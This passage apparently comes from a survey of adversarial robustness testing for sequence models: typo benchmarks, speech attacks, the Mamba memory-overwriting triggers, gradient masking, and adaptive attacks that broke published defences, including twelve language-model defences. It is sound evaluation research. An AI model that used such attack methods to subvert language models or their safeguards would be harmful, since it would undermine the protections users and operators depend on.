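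Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compared real human errors with artificial ones. They collected the real errors from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, and inserted them wherever a matching word occurred, which affected about 40% to 50% of the words. For the artificial errors, they swapped neighbouring letters, scrambled whole words or replaced a letter with one from an adjacent key. The table gives BLEU scores for three recurrent models translating Czech into English. The first two read individual characters, and Nematus reads fragments of words.

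| Model | Clean text | Swapped letters | Wrong keys | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
| Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

Nematus scored lowest on both kinds of artificial error and highest on real ones, so a benchmark of artificial typos would have ranked these models wrongly for real text. In German, however, charCNN scored highest on all three kinds of error.

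Training on artificial errors did not help with real ones either. A French charCNN model trained on wrong-key errors scored 38.88 on those errors but 16.86 on real ones, slightly less than the 17.42 it scored without that training. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 real German errors and found that a third were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were missing letters, two kinds that their artificial errors did not include.

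*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported more hopeful results from training on a broader mixture of artificial errors, which recovered 20% of the BLEU score lost to real errors in Czech and 50% in German. But it made no significant difference on MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts with professional translations. Peters and Martins (2024) help explain why in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* Only about 2% of the English words in part of MTNT are misspelled, and there is no corrected version for comparison, so a low score may come from slang or unfamiliar topics instead of spelling.

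Peters and Martins also found that newer translation models cope much better with typos. Using COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, they estimated how many points a model would lose if every word contained an error. If those errors were swapped letters, a conventional English-French Transformer would lose 71 points, the multilingual model NLLB would lose 22, and GPT-3.5 would lose about 4. On clean text, all three scored within about a point of one another. Size alone does not explain the difference, because a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters did nearly as badly as the conventional one.

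Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open language models in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* and found that typos still consistently lowered their performance. Typos harmed translation into English more than translation from English.

### Do noise benchmarks and attacks rank speech models alike?

Recent speech benchmarks cover a much wider range of ordinary conditions. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) tests 40 recognizers on accented, emotional and conversational speech with realistic background noise. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) has 690 hours of speech, including dialects, children and older adults. It reports that low error rates on standard benchmarks often overestimate robustness. *WildASR*, the test suite in *Back to Basics* (2026), applies controlled changes to real human speech, which makes the cause of a failure easier to identify.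 *RSA-Bench* (2026) places speech in complex acoustic scenes to test language models that take audio as input.

In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested the same recognizers on ordinary disturbances and gradient attacks. Their 114 scenarios include accents, meetings, echoes and changes of pitch. For each scenario, they subtract a model's word error rate on clean speech from its rate under the disturbance. For ordinary disturbances, they also adjust the result for how badly each one degrades the sound. The attacks compute either a separate noise for each recording or one universal noise for all recordings. The table shows six of the nine English models in their main comparison, and lower is better in every column.

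| Model | Ordinary disturbances (adjusted score) | Noise made for each recording (added error, points) | Universal noise (added error, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet RNN-T | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Canary | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| HuBERT XL | 33.5 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| Whisper base | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

The rankings differ sharply. Wav2vec 2.0 large did worst on ordinary disturbances and best against noise made for each recording. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between these two rankings is about −0.3, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Between ordinary disturbances and universal noise, it is about +0.3. With only nine models, several from the same families, neither figure differs reliably from zero. Shah and colleagues found that, across all the models they tested, those with fewer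 errors on clean speech tended to be more robust, but the relationship was much weaker for attacks.

The two kinds of attack also rank the recognizers differently. Whisper base was the hardest of the nine to disrupt with universal noise and the easiest to disrupt with noise made for each recording, while wav2vec 2.0 large was the reverse. So even a ranking by "adversarial robustness" depends on the threat model. It also depends on how well the search for disruptive noise worked on each recognizer, because an attack has to compute new noise for each one, whereas a test with café noise can use the same noise for all of them.

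## Which architectures and time steps are most sensitive

Self-attention, the core of the Transformer, lets each word draw directly on every other word, while an LSTM passes everything through its hidden state. *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* (Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this difference makes Transformers harder to attack than LSTMs, mainly by replacing a single word.

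### One changed word

For sentiment analysis, they trained three classifiers on Yelp reviews: an LSTM with an attention layer, the pretrained Transformer BERT, and a smaller BERT without pretraining. They attacked 100 reviews that all three had classified correctly. The strongest attacks blank out each word in turn, find the position where the output probabilities change most, and try replacements there. The table gives the share of reviews on which each attack succeeded.

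| Attack | LSTM | BERT | BERT without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Synonym from a list | 27% | 6% | 15% |
| Weakest position, replacement chosen for similarity | 78% | 50% | 53% |
| Word with the most attention | 62% | 17% | 35% |
| Word with the least attention | 16% | 11% | 32% |

The BERT without pretraining gives the cleanest comparison with the LSTM. The strongest attack in the table succeeded 25 percentage points less often against this BERT than against the LSTM, so pretraining does not explain the gap. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that self-attentive models are consistently harder to attack, but the last row contradicts this, since replacing the least-attended word fooled the BERT without pretraining twice as often as the LSTM.

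People also judged the altered reviews. They gave the original label to 68.8% of those made to fool BERT but only 52.1% of those made to fool the LSTM, which is close to guessing. The attack measures similarity with the target model's own embeddings, so it may have allowed worse replacements on the LSTM. If these shares apply to all successful attacks, the attack fooled the model but not people about 34% of the time for BERT and 41% for the LSTM, a much smaller gap than the one between 50% and 78%.

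On natural language inference, the strongest attacks succeeded 95% of the time against an LSTM and 75% against BERT. In translation, changing up to three words forced a chosen keyword into the output for 27.5% of sentences with an LSTM and 10.5% with a Transformer. A typo in one word per sentence cut the LSTM's BLEU score from 25.10 to 13.44 and the Transformer's from 34.90 to 26.02. The Transformer was a ready-made public model and translated much better to begin with, so architecture was not the only difference between the two models.

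Cheng and colleagues report a similar result for Seq2Sick. Their one-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate on a Transformer than on their LSTMs and required larger changes to the input. The attack almost never failed on the LSTMs, which implies a success rate of about 83% on the Transformer. But the Transformer used word fragments as input and the LSTMs used whole words, which changes both the available replacements and what counts as a keyword.

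These rates also depend heavily on the attack's search method. Seq2Sick forced one keyword into every caption it tried on an LSTM translator. The attack by Hsieh and colleagues had a 27.5% success rate on an LSTM trained on the same number of sentence pairs, though with different test sentences. On Transformers, the later attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues forced the German word "Krieg" into about three times as many translations as Seq2Sick did. Much of a Transformer's apparent robustness can therefore come from a search method that does not suit it.

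### How a change spreads through attention

Hsieh and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the Transformer's lower rates. In a self-attention layer, the weight that word i gives to word j depends on the score

s(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ Q Kᵀ x(j),

where x(i) and x(j) are the words' embeddings, and Q and K are learned matrices. If an attacker changes one word's embedding by Δ, only one of the scores that any other word i uses will change, by x(i)ᵀ Q Kᵀ Δ. Suppose the embeddings have length 1 and point in random directions in d dimensions. The average size of the change is then at most Cδ/√d, where δ is the length of Δ and C depends on the matrices. With C = δ = 1 and d = 400, this is 0.05. In a recurrent network, the same replacement alters every later hidden state.

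The proof concerns an average, while an attacker looks for the worst word and replacement. It also leaves out the changed word's own content, which the layer passes on to every word that attends to it. A recurrent network whose memory fades quickly may have only slightly different later states after a word is replaced. The researchers' measurements are more direct evidence. Replacing one word shifted the LSTM's embeddings by 83% of their length on average, and BERT's by 56%.

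### Speech recognizers change places

For speech, whether LSTMs or Transformers are more sensitive depends on the attack. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj tested an LSTM and a Transformer encoder-decoder, both trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. They also tested each encoder alone as a CTC recognizer. The table shows results for Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack and an untargeted genetic attack, each on 100 recordings. A higher signal-to-noise ratio means quieter noise.

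| Recognizer | Targeted attack: exact target | Targeted attack: signal-to-noise ratio | Word error rate before and after the genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention decoder | 66% | 14 dB | 5.0%, 25.5% |
| LSTM with CTC | 91% | 23 dB | 6.2%, 24.3% |
| Transformer with attention decoder | 100% | 37 dB | 4.1%, 21.6% |
| Transformer with CTC | 100% | 40 dB | 5.9%, 20.6% |

The targeted attack added about 200 times as much noise power to the LSTM encoder-decoder's input as to its Transformer counterpart's, and still failed on a third of the recordings. By this test, the Transformers are much weaker. But they held up better than the LSTMs when Olivier and Raj used projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps within a fixed noise limit, to cause errors of any kind.

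A recognizer could be easy to confuse but hard to steer towards a chosen sentence. The LSTMs' resistance to steering is doubtful, however. Qin and colleagues reached the exact target on every recording they tried against Lingvo, which also uses LSTMs, so the failures in the table may come from the attack's search. Olivier and Raj could not explain the reversal and recommended testing new models with several attacks.

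Both gradient attacks were less effective against the attention-based recognizers than against the CTC ones. Olivier and Raj suspect that the extra depth of an encoder-decoder makes its gradients less useful to an attacker without making the model more robust. Results from the genetic attack, which needs no gradients, are consistent with this explanation. Under that attack, the error rate was about one point higher for the attention-based versions than for the CTC versions, a difference too small to show that CTC is better.

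### Training on noisy speech

A model's training can also affect how easily an attack succeeds. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four kinds of speech recognizer on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, with and without augmentation. The full augmentation varied the speed by 5% and added background noise and echoes. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack 300 times on each model. Each cell gives the result without augmentation, then with full augmentation.

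| Recognizer | Word error rate on noisy speech | Attack success | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 5.4%, 5.1% | 100%, 100% | −35.4 dB, −35.4 dB |
| Recurrent sequence-to-sequence 1 | 19.5%, 11.5% | 88.3%, 74.0% | −27.2 dB, −23.9 dB |
| Recurrent sequence-to-sequence 2 | 21.1%, 14.4% | 98.3%, 96.0% | −42.0 dB, −37.7 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9%, 18.9% | 100%, 100% | −56.3 dB, −54.9 dB |

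The recurrent models gained most, both on ordinary noise and under attack. Pizzi and colleagues point out that the other two rely more on pretrained parts, one of which had already been exposed to noisy speech. Even so, the gain is modest, since an attack that works 74% of the time is still a serious threat and the fall from 98.3% to 96.0% could be chance. The attack also stopped after 3,000 steps, so some failed attempts might have succeeded with more time.

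The two recurrent models have the same basic architecture but differ in the number of word fragments they use (5,000 or 1,000) and in the language model that helps choose the words. Without augmentation, their distortions differ by 15 dB, far more than the 3 to 4 dB that noise training added. In a study with one model per architecture, researchers could easily mistake the effect of such details for an effect of the architecture.

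The Transformer was again the easiest to steer. Pizzi and colleagues used the attack software that Olivier and Raj had released, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

### Early and late disturbances

The effect of an attack on a recurrent model also depends on when it happens. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change and use the predictions to choose actions. The four agents it tested, all from the Dreamer family, control simulated robots. At each step, an agent receives a camera image, updates a recurrent state and acts. The attacks add noise to the images, with a limit on the change to each pixel.

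The table covers two of the agents on four control tasks. Each score is an average over five gradient attacks and several noise limits, with a maximum of 1.

| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 | 0.90 |
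| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Attacking the first half generally did more harm than attacking the second, although both attacks altered the same number of frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent state. By the chain rule, each later step multiplies a small change in the state by another factor, and the changes from all the attacked frames add up. Suppose this factor is always 0.9 and each attacked frame shifts the state by 1. After ten clean frames, 0.35 of a single shift remains. If the attacker repeats the shift at every frame, the total approaches 10, but if the attacker repeats it only every fourth frame, the total never exceeds about 2.9. With a factor of 0.5, only 0.001 of a single shift remains after ten clean frames, and the total cannot exceed 2. Clean frames therefore let the agent recover, which fits the high scores in the last two rows.

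The scores alone do not prove that the hidden state caused the lasting harm. A robot that falls over during the first half begins the second half on the ground, even if its hidden state is accurate. Zhang and colleagues also note that an attack in the second half has less time to do damage. A cleaner test would wait until the attack stops, then replace the corrupted state with one computed from clean images and leave the robot where it is. If the robot then recovered much faster, the hidden state would be responsible.

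When a model gives a single answer at the end, late inputs can matter far more than early ones. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) had sequence models classify small photographs, each read as a series of 1,024 pixels. They added random noise to the first or last 32 pixels and measured accuracy, which would be 10% from guessing.

| Model | No noise | First 32 pixels | Last 32 pixels |
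|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

The first three are state space models or close relatives. Wang and colleagues prove that in one layer of such a model, an input's influence on a later output shrinks exponentially with the distance between them, provided the factors that carry the state forward lie between 0 and 1. How fast it shrinks depends on the largest factor. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves 0.003% of the influence, but a factor of 0.999 leaves 90%. The researchers call their test an adversarial attack, but they used random noise, and optimised noise on the first pixels might do more harm.

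The two studies are compatible because their models produce outputs at different times. A disturbance early in an episode can spoil many later actions, while the photo classifier produces its answer right after the last pixel. The most sensitive step therefore depends on both when the model produces its output and how well it retains earlier inputs. For some recurrent classifiers, formal proofs can bound how much the input at a single step can change without changing the predicted class.

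### Overwriting Mamba's memory

Mamba language models have a more specific weakness because the current token determines how much of the old state they keep and how much they add. This lets them retain information selectively, but Le Mercier and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit it with tokens that shrink the old state and add a large new term. If each of six tokens keeps at most 30% of the old state, less than 0.1% of it remains. In the best run of a simple search that added one token at a time, six tokens left the first layer in almost the same state whether or not other text had come before them (cosine similarity 0.997, where 1 means the same direction).

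In the memory test, models read the abstract of a research paper, a short trigger phrase, and six unrelated abstracts, then answered true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Mamba-2.8b scored 0.242 without a trigger, and seven triggers in ordinary language lowered this by 62% on average. The effect on accuracy was smaller. The model answered about 62% of the questions correctly without a trigger, and five of the triggers reduced this by five to eight percentage points. The other two had no significant effect.

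It is harder to show that the architecture is the cause. Pythia-2.8b, a Transformer of the same size as Mamba-2.8b and trained on the same data, did not get worse on average, but it scored only 0.033 to begin with. SmolLM3, another Transformer, kept its score of 1.000, but unlike Mamba-2.8b it had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. Jamba, a large instruction-tuned hybrid in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers, also withstood the ordinary-language triggers. Either its attention layers or its tuning could have protected it. Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no instruction-tuned pure Mamba of similar size that could settle the question, and they base their claim about the architecture on the mechanism.

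Overwriting the first layer is not enough to cause forgetting. Most triggers from a genetic search overwrote it more completely than those from the earlier search, but did less damage than the ordinary-language triggers. The original triggers had mixed effects on the newer Mamba-2 and sometimes raised its score. A search aimed at Mamba-2 then found triggers that reduced its score to zero, so the mixed results were weak evidence of its robustness.

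### Forecasts that amplify errors

The factors that carry Mamba's state forward stay below 1, so old disturbances fade. Other state space models have no such limit, so a disturbance can grow. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) analyses Spacetime, which predicts a series of measurements from its recent values. In a simplified linear version, the forecast is a matrix multiplied by the input, and the matrix contains powers of the model's state matrices. These powers get higher as the input or the forecast gets longer.

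In one experiment, Anand and Pappas's model used 84 hours of electricity consumption to predict the next 12. If a state matrix stretched a disturbance by 10% per step, 12 steps would multiply it by about 3, and 84 steps by about 3,000. In tests on a noisy sine wave, the error from an attack grew with the length of both the input and the forecast. But in the test with longer inputs, the encoder's matrix was stable, with a largest eigenvalue of 0.87 to 0.93, so an unstable encoder cannot explain why the error grew there.

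### What a fair comparison needs

Most of these studies run the same attack on every model and compare the success rates. Each rate depends on how well the attack suits the model as well as on how robust the model is. For example, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested five models on images of handwritten digits, first with a ten-step gradient attack and then with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on attacked images with a method called TRADES.

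| Model | Ten-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | 99.1% | 89.0% |
| DSS | 99.0% | 89.5% |
| S5 | 98.2% | 81.2% |
| Mamba | 98.9% | 53.0% |
| Mega, which adds attention | 99.1% | 11.1% |

The five models look equally strong under the ten-step attack, but AutoAttack separates them by up to 78 points. With ordinary training, Mamba kept 25.5% accuracy under the ten-step attack and S4 kept 4.6%, but AutoAttack reduced both to about 0.1%. On small colour photographs, after training on the ten-step attack, Mega had the highest accuracy of the five under that attack and the lowest under AutoAttack.

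A poorly chosen attack can also miss a weakness altogether. Anand and Pappas compared a gradient attack on their forecaster with a simpler attack that needs no access to the model. The simpler attack scales recent measurements up or down, stopping before an alarm would go off. On data about US births, the forecaster's average error was 379 without an attack, 380 under the gradient attack and 922 under the simpler one. Both attacks require the true future values or a good estimate of them.

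To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would need to train each model several times and compare models of similar size and accuracy that share the same training data, tokenization, and training objective. The four agents in ARB4WM share a recurrent structure and differ mainly in their training objectives, yet one attack left them with scores from 0.39 to 0.66 on robot-arm tasks.

The attacker's goal and budget should be the same for every model, but testers should adjust the loss, step size and number of steps to each model until further effort stops helping. They should also include attacks that exploit each architecture's weaknesses and at least one that needs no gradients. An input counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it. If one attack breaks 60 of 100 inputs and another breaks 50, with 30 in common, the model has failed on 80. For text, people should also confirm that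 the attack hasn't changed the correct answer.

A comparison of time steps should also keep the number of altered steps and the size of the changes fixed. It should report separately how far each change was from the output and how many outputs followed it.

None of these studies meets all the conditions for comparing architectures. Olivier and Raj came close, with shared training data and several kinds of attack, but they kept each attack's settings, apart from the noise limits, the same for every recognizer.

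## Why a failed attack does not show robustness

When an attack on a model finds nothing, it is tempting to conclude that there was nothing to find. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The attack found no change within the budget that makes the model fail.
2. If such a change existed, the attack would have found it.
3. Therefore no such change exists.

If an attack finds no adversarial example, and it would have found one if any existed, then none exists. The test establishes the first premise, but the second is a claim about the attack and needs separate evidence. Seq2Sick's first method failed on all 100 inputs even though adversarial examples existed, and Houdini's failures with dissimilar target phrases did not show how well Carlini and Wagner's attack would work.

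Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, expressed the problem as a formula. Let L be the model's error rate when an ideal attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. Researchers can rarely calculate L, so they run a particular attack f and report the error rate L̂(f) that it causes. The difference is what Uesato and colleagues call the model's obscurity to that attack:

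obscurity(f) = L − L̂(f).

An attack's obscurity, the gap between the error rate it causes and the rate the ideal attack would cause, is never negative, because no attack can do more damage than the ideal one. If an attack causes errors on 20% of inputs, the obscurity could be anything from 0 to 80 percentage points. An error rate on ordinary inputs may be too high or too low by chance, and testing more inputs reduces that uncertainty. It does not remove the bias from a weak attack, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend asking whether the test would detect failures if the model had any.

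### The size of the search

A tester could make the second premise true by trying every allowed change. The table shows how long this would take for a 30-word sentence and a 10,000-word vocabulary, at 1,000 tests per second.

| Words changed | Variants | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 299,970 | 5 minutes |
| Two | 4.35 × 10^10 | About 500 days |
| Three | 4 × 10^15 | About 130,000 years |

A tighter limit on the attacker's changes can make a complete search possible. If the attacker may only choose among eight synonyms for each word, there are about 2.1 million ways to change exactly three words, and testing them all takes 35 minutes. For sound, even a very tight limit leaves far too many variants to test. If each of the 16,000 samples in one second of speech may stay the same or move up or down by one level, there are about 10^7634 variants.

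An attack that makes 5,000 queries therefore tests about one in nine million of the two-word variants. It can still succeed because gradients or the results of earlier queries guide it towards promising changes. If that guidance is misleading, a failed attack is little evidence that the untested variants would also fail.

### What random tests can establish

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 of the two-word variants at random and the model handles all of them correctly. If a share r of all variants caused failures, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^1000, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.003. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the variants cause failures.

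But 0.3% of 4.35 × 10^10 is about 130 million variants, and an attacker needs only one. The bound applies only to inputs that arise in the same random way as the test inputs, not to an input that someone has chosen because it causes a failure.

*Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) compares random and gradient-based attacks on an LSTM that detects malicious software. The LSTM reads the sequence of API calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. The attacker may add calls but not remove any, so that the malware still works. Adding random calls hid the malware 23% of the time, while attacks that used gradients to choose the calls succeeded almost every time, with far fewer additions.

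### How an attack misses failures that exist

An attack's search can stop at a local optimum, a point that no single step improves. In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives a review an 80% probability of being positive. Replacing one word raises this to 85%, and replacing another raises it to 84%, but replacing both lowers it to 40%. An attack that keeps only replacements that lower the probability rejects each of these and never tries them together.

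An attack can also fail because the search stopped too early. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) reports that gradient attacks on standard image benchmarks generally need 100 to 1,000 steps, but some cases have taken a million. Attacks without gradients often need more than 100,000 queries.

More computing time does not help if the attack maximises the wrong quantity. Suppose a recognizer transcribes ten words correctly, each with a probability of 0.98, and an attack tries to raise the total cross-entropy. One change lowers all ten probabilities to 0.6, which raises the loss by 4.9 but leaves every correct word the most probable. Another lowers one probability to 0.4 and gives a wrong word 0.55, which raises the loss by only 0.9 but changes the transcript. A perfect optimiser would choose the first change, and the attack would fail. *On Adaptive Attacks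 to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls such a loss inconsistent, because a higher loss does not always mean a stronger attack.

Some models contain steps that have no useful derivative. For example, a model might round its input u to one decimal place and give the correct label a score of 1 − 5 × round(u). The model fails when this score drops below zero. At u = 0, a tiny change in u leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But the model still fails at u = 0.3, where the score is −0.5.

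The attacker can get around the rounding in two ways. One way is to keep the rounding when calculating the score but ignore it when calculating the derivative, which gives −5 and correctly suggests raising u. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) developed this into a general method, and Carlini and Wagner treated MP3 compression in the same way. The other is to compare the scores at u = 0.1 and u = −0.1, which are 0.5 and 1.5, so the slope between them is (0.5 − 1.5) / 0.2 = −5.

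The gates of an LSTM can cause the same problem even when the design includes no rounding. If the weighted sum inside a forget gate is 20, its sigmoid is 0.999999998, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. A program that calculates the slope as σ × (1 − σ) then gets zero, so no gradient passes through the saturated gate. Yet a different word might lower the sum to −2, where the gate's value is 0.12 and it erases most of the memory.

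Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, examined image networks with saturated activations, which other researchers had proposed as a defence. The original attacks failed because the gradients were either exactly zero or numerically unstable. With a simple method for getting more stable gradients, the networks were easy to attack.

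Saturation can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes image networks, trained on voting data, that often gave one label a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Two of the networks had zero gradients during attacks because of the limits of floating-point arithmetic. On a third, a larger budget did not always make the attack more successful, even though it allows every change that a smaller budget does.

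All these defects of the gradient are forms of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. Masking also affects robustness scores that rely on gradients, such as CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues designed to estimate the smallest change to an input that would fool the model. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that CLEVER can overestimate the size of this change when the model includes a staircase function, which is flat between its steps.

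A small gradient is sometimes accurate. In a recurrent network whose memory fades quickly, an early word may have a tiny gradient because it has little effect on the output. To distinguish this from a misleading gradient, a tester has to make larger changes to the word and check how the output changes.

### Re-testing defences for image classifiers

Most of the evidence that attacks miss failures in practice comes from image classifiers. Researchers would propose a defence and report that it withstood attacks, and others would then design an attack for that particular defence, which is called an adaptive attack.

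Uesato and colleagues re-tested five defences. Where gradients were unavailable or useless, they used SPSA. This method nudges all the input numbers at once in random directions, measures the loss, measures it again with the opposite nudge, and averages the resulting slopes over many draws. The table shows accuracy under attack before and after the re-test.

| Defence | Earlier attack | Re-test |
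|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the input | 15% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which shifts an image towards more typical ones | 75% | Under 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | Under 1% |
| A network that removes adversarial noise | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images | 47% | Just under 47% |

The noise-removing network had won a competition against more than 100 attacks by people who did not know which defence they were attacking. Its developers tested it on images computed against the classifier alone. But the network is differentiable, so Uesato and colleagues could treat the network and the classifier as a single model and calculate gradients through both. An ordinary gradient attack then reduced the accuracy from 75% to zero.

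Developers of nine defences at a leading 2018 machine learning conference claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the attack limits that the developers had set. Because they included every defence that met their criteria, they could not have inflated the share that failed by picking easy targets.

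They found three causes of masking: steps with no useful derivative, randomness in the defence, and gradients that vanish or explode during a long calculation. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws, as Qin and colleagues did with simulated rooms. The long calculations came from defences that ran a network repeatedly, using each output as the next input. A recurrent network has the same structure, so a gradient attack on a long sequence can have the same problem even if the model has no defence.

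Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined, though almost all of these had already faced adaptive attacks. The developers had often reused an attack that had worked against an earlier defence without changing it for the new one.

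One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the input alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is of little use for finding an attack. The new attacks on all thirteen used only known techniques and were simpler than the developers' own attacks. All but one of the defence teams replied to Tramèr and colleagues, and all that replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

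Tramèr and colleagues succeeded against all thirteen defences they attacked, which shows that "we tried an adaptive attack" is weak support for the second premise. It does not show that every defence fails. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, and in many cases their attacks lowered the accuracy without bringing it to zero. They also say that some of the ideas may still have merit.

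### A 2026 test with the wrong goal

AutoAttack, the suite of four attacks that sharply separated the state space models, became a standard test partly because it avoids many of these problems. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that AutoAttack greatly overestimates the robustness of one defence. This defence gives every real class a dummy partner, so a classifier for cats and dogs also has the classes "dummy cat" and "dummy dog". During training, the classifier learns to put attacked cat pictures in "dummy cat". In use, the defence converts that answer back to "cat".

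Suppose an attack changes the logits for a picture of a cat as follows:

| | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Dummy dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A standard attack is designed to make any other logit larger than the one for "cat". If that logit is "dummy cat", the attack has met its goal, but the defence still outputs "cat". To cause a real error, the attack must push both "cat" and "dummy cat" below one of the other logits. When Yu and colleagues gave their attack this goal, the measured robustness of a leading defence of this kind fell from 58.61% to 29.52% on small colour photographs.

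They write that AutoAttack "certifies" the higher figure, but only a proof could certify it, and a better attack might reduce the lower figure too.

The same pattern has appeared in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve recent defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. The original papers for most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

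### Defences for recurrent classifiers

Defences for sequence models have been re-tested less often. Rosenberg and colleagues re-tested their defences in the study that proposed them. Their main defence, sequence squeezing, groups API calls with similar roles and replaces each group with one representative, which reduces 314 kinds of call to 157. The LSTM classifies both the original and the squeezed sequence, and if its two confidence scores differ by more than 0.18, the system treats the program as an attack.

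The table shows the share of altered malware that the defended system still caught. The ordinary white-box attack uses the classifier's gradients but ignores the defence.

| Defence | Random changes | Ordinary white-box attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence squeezing | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Nine models, each reading a different stretch of the sequence | 86% | 86% | 23% |
| Label of the most similar training example | 41% | 89% | 12% |
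| Detection of call patterns typical of attacks | 100% | 75% | 12% |
| Adversarial training | 99% | 48% | 11% |

A tester who used only random changes would have rated adversarial training as highly as sequence squeezing. An attacker who adapts to squeezing adds only calls that survive it, and alters the original and squeezed versions together until their scores nearly agree. This attack succeeds 61% of the time. Rosenberg and colleagues report in their abstract that their methods cut the success of attacks from 99.9% to 15%, but this holds only for attackers who ignore the defence.

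The 39% may be too high, because the attack on squeezing stops after ten rounds. Rosenberg and colleagues rank squeezing as the best defence against an adaptive attacker, but they designed a different adaptive attack for each defence, so the ranking also reflects how good each attack was.

Squeezing adapts an image defence that adaptive attacks had already defeated. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports those attacks, and also reports that combining several weak defences gave little extra protection. Rosenberg and colleagues knew of attacks on the image version but expected adaptive attacks on malware classifiers to be harder, since the altered program must still work. Their own adaptive attack usually succeeded.

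### Defences for speech recognition

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, defended the recurrent recognizer DeepSpeech 2 by passing the sound through a vocoder, a network that rebuilds a waveform from a compressed summary of its frequencies. They hoped this would remove the adversarial noise. They also trained the recognizer on noisy speech, and tested it with Qin and colleagues' masked attack on 100 recordings.

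| Test | Word error rate against the speaker's words | Word error rate against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| Both defences, attack ignores the vocoder | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| Both defences, attack includes the vocoder | 97.6% | 93.0% |

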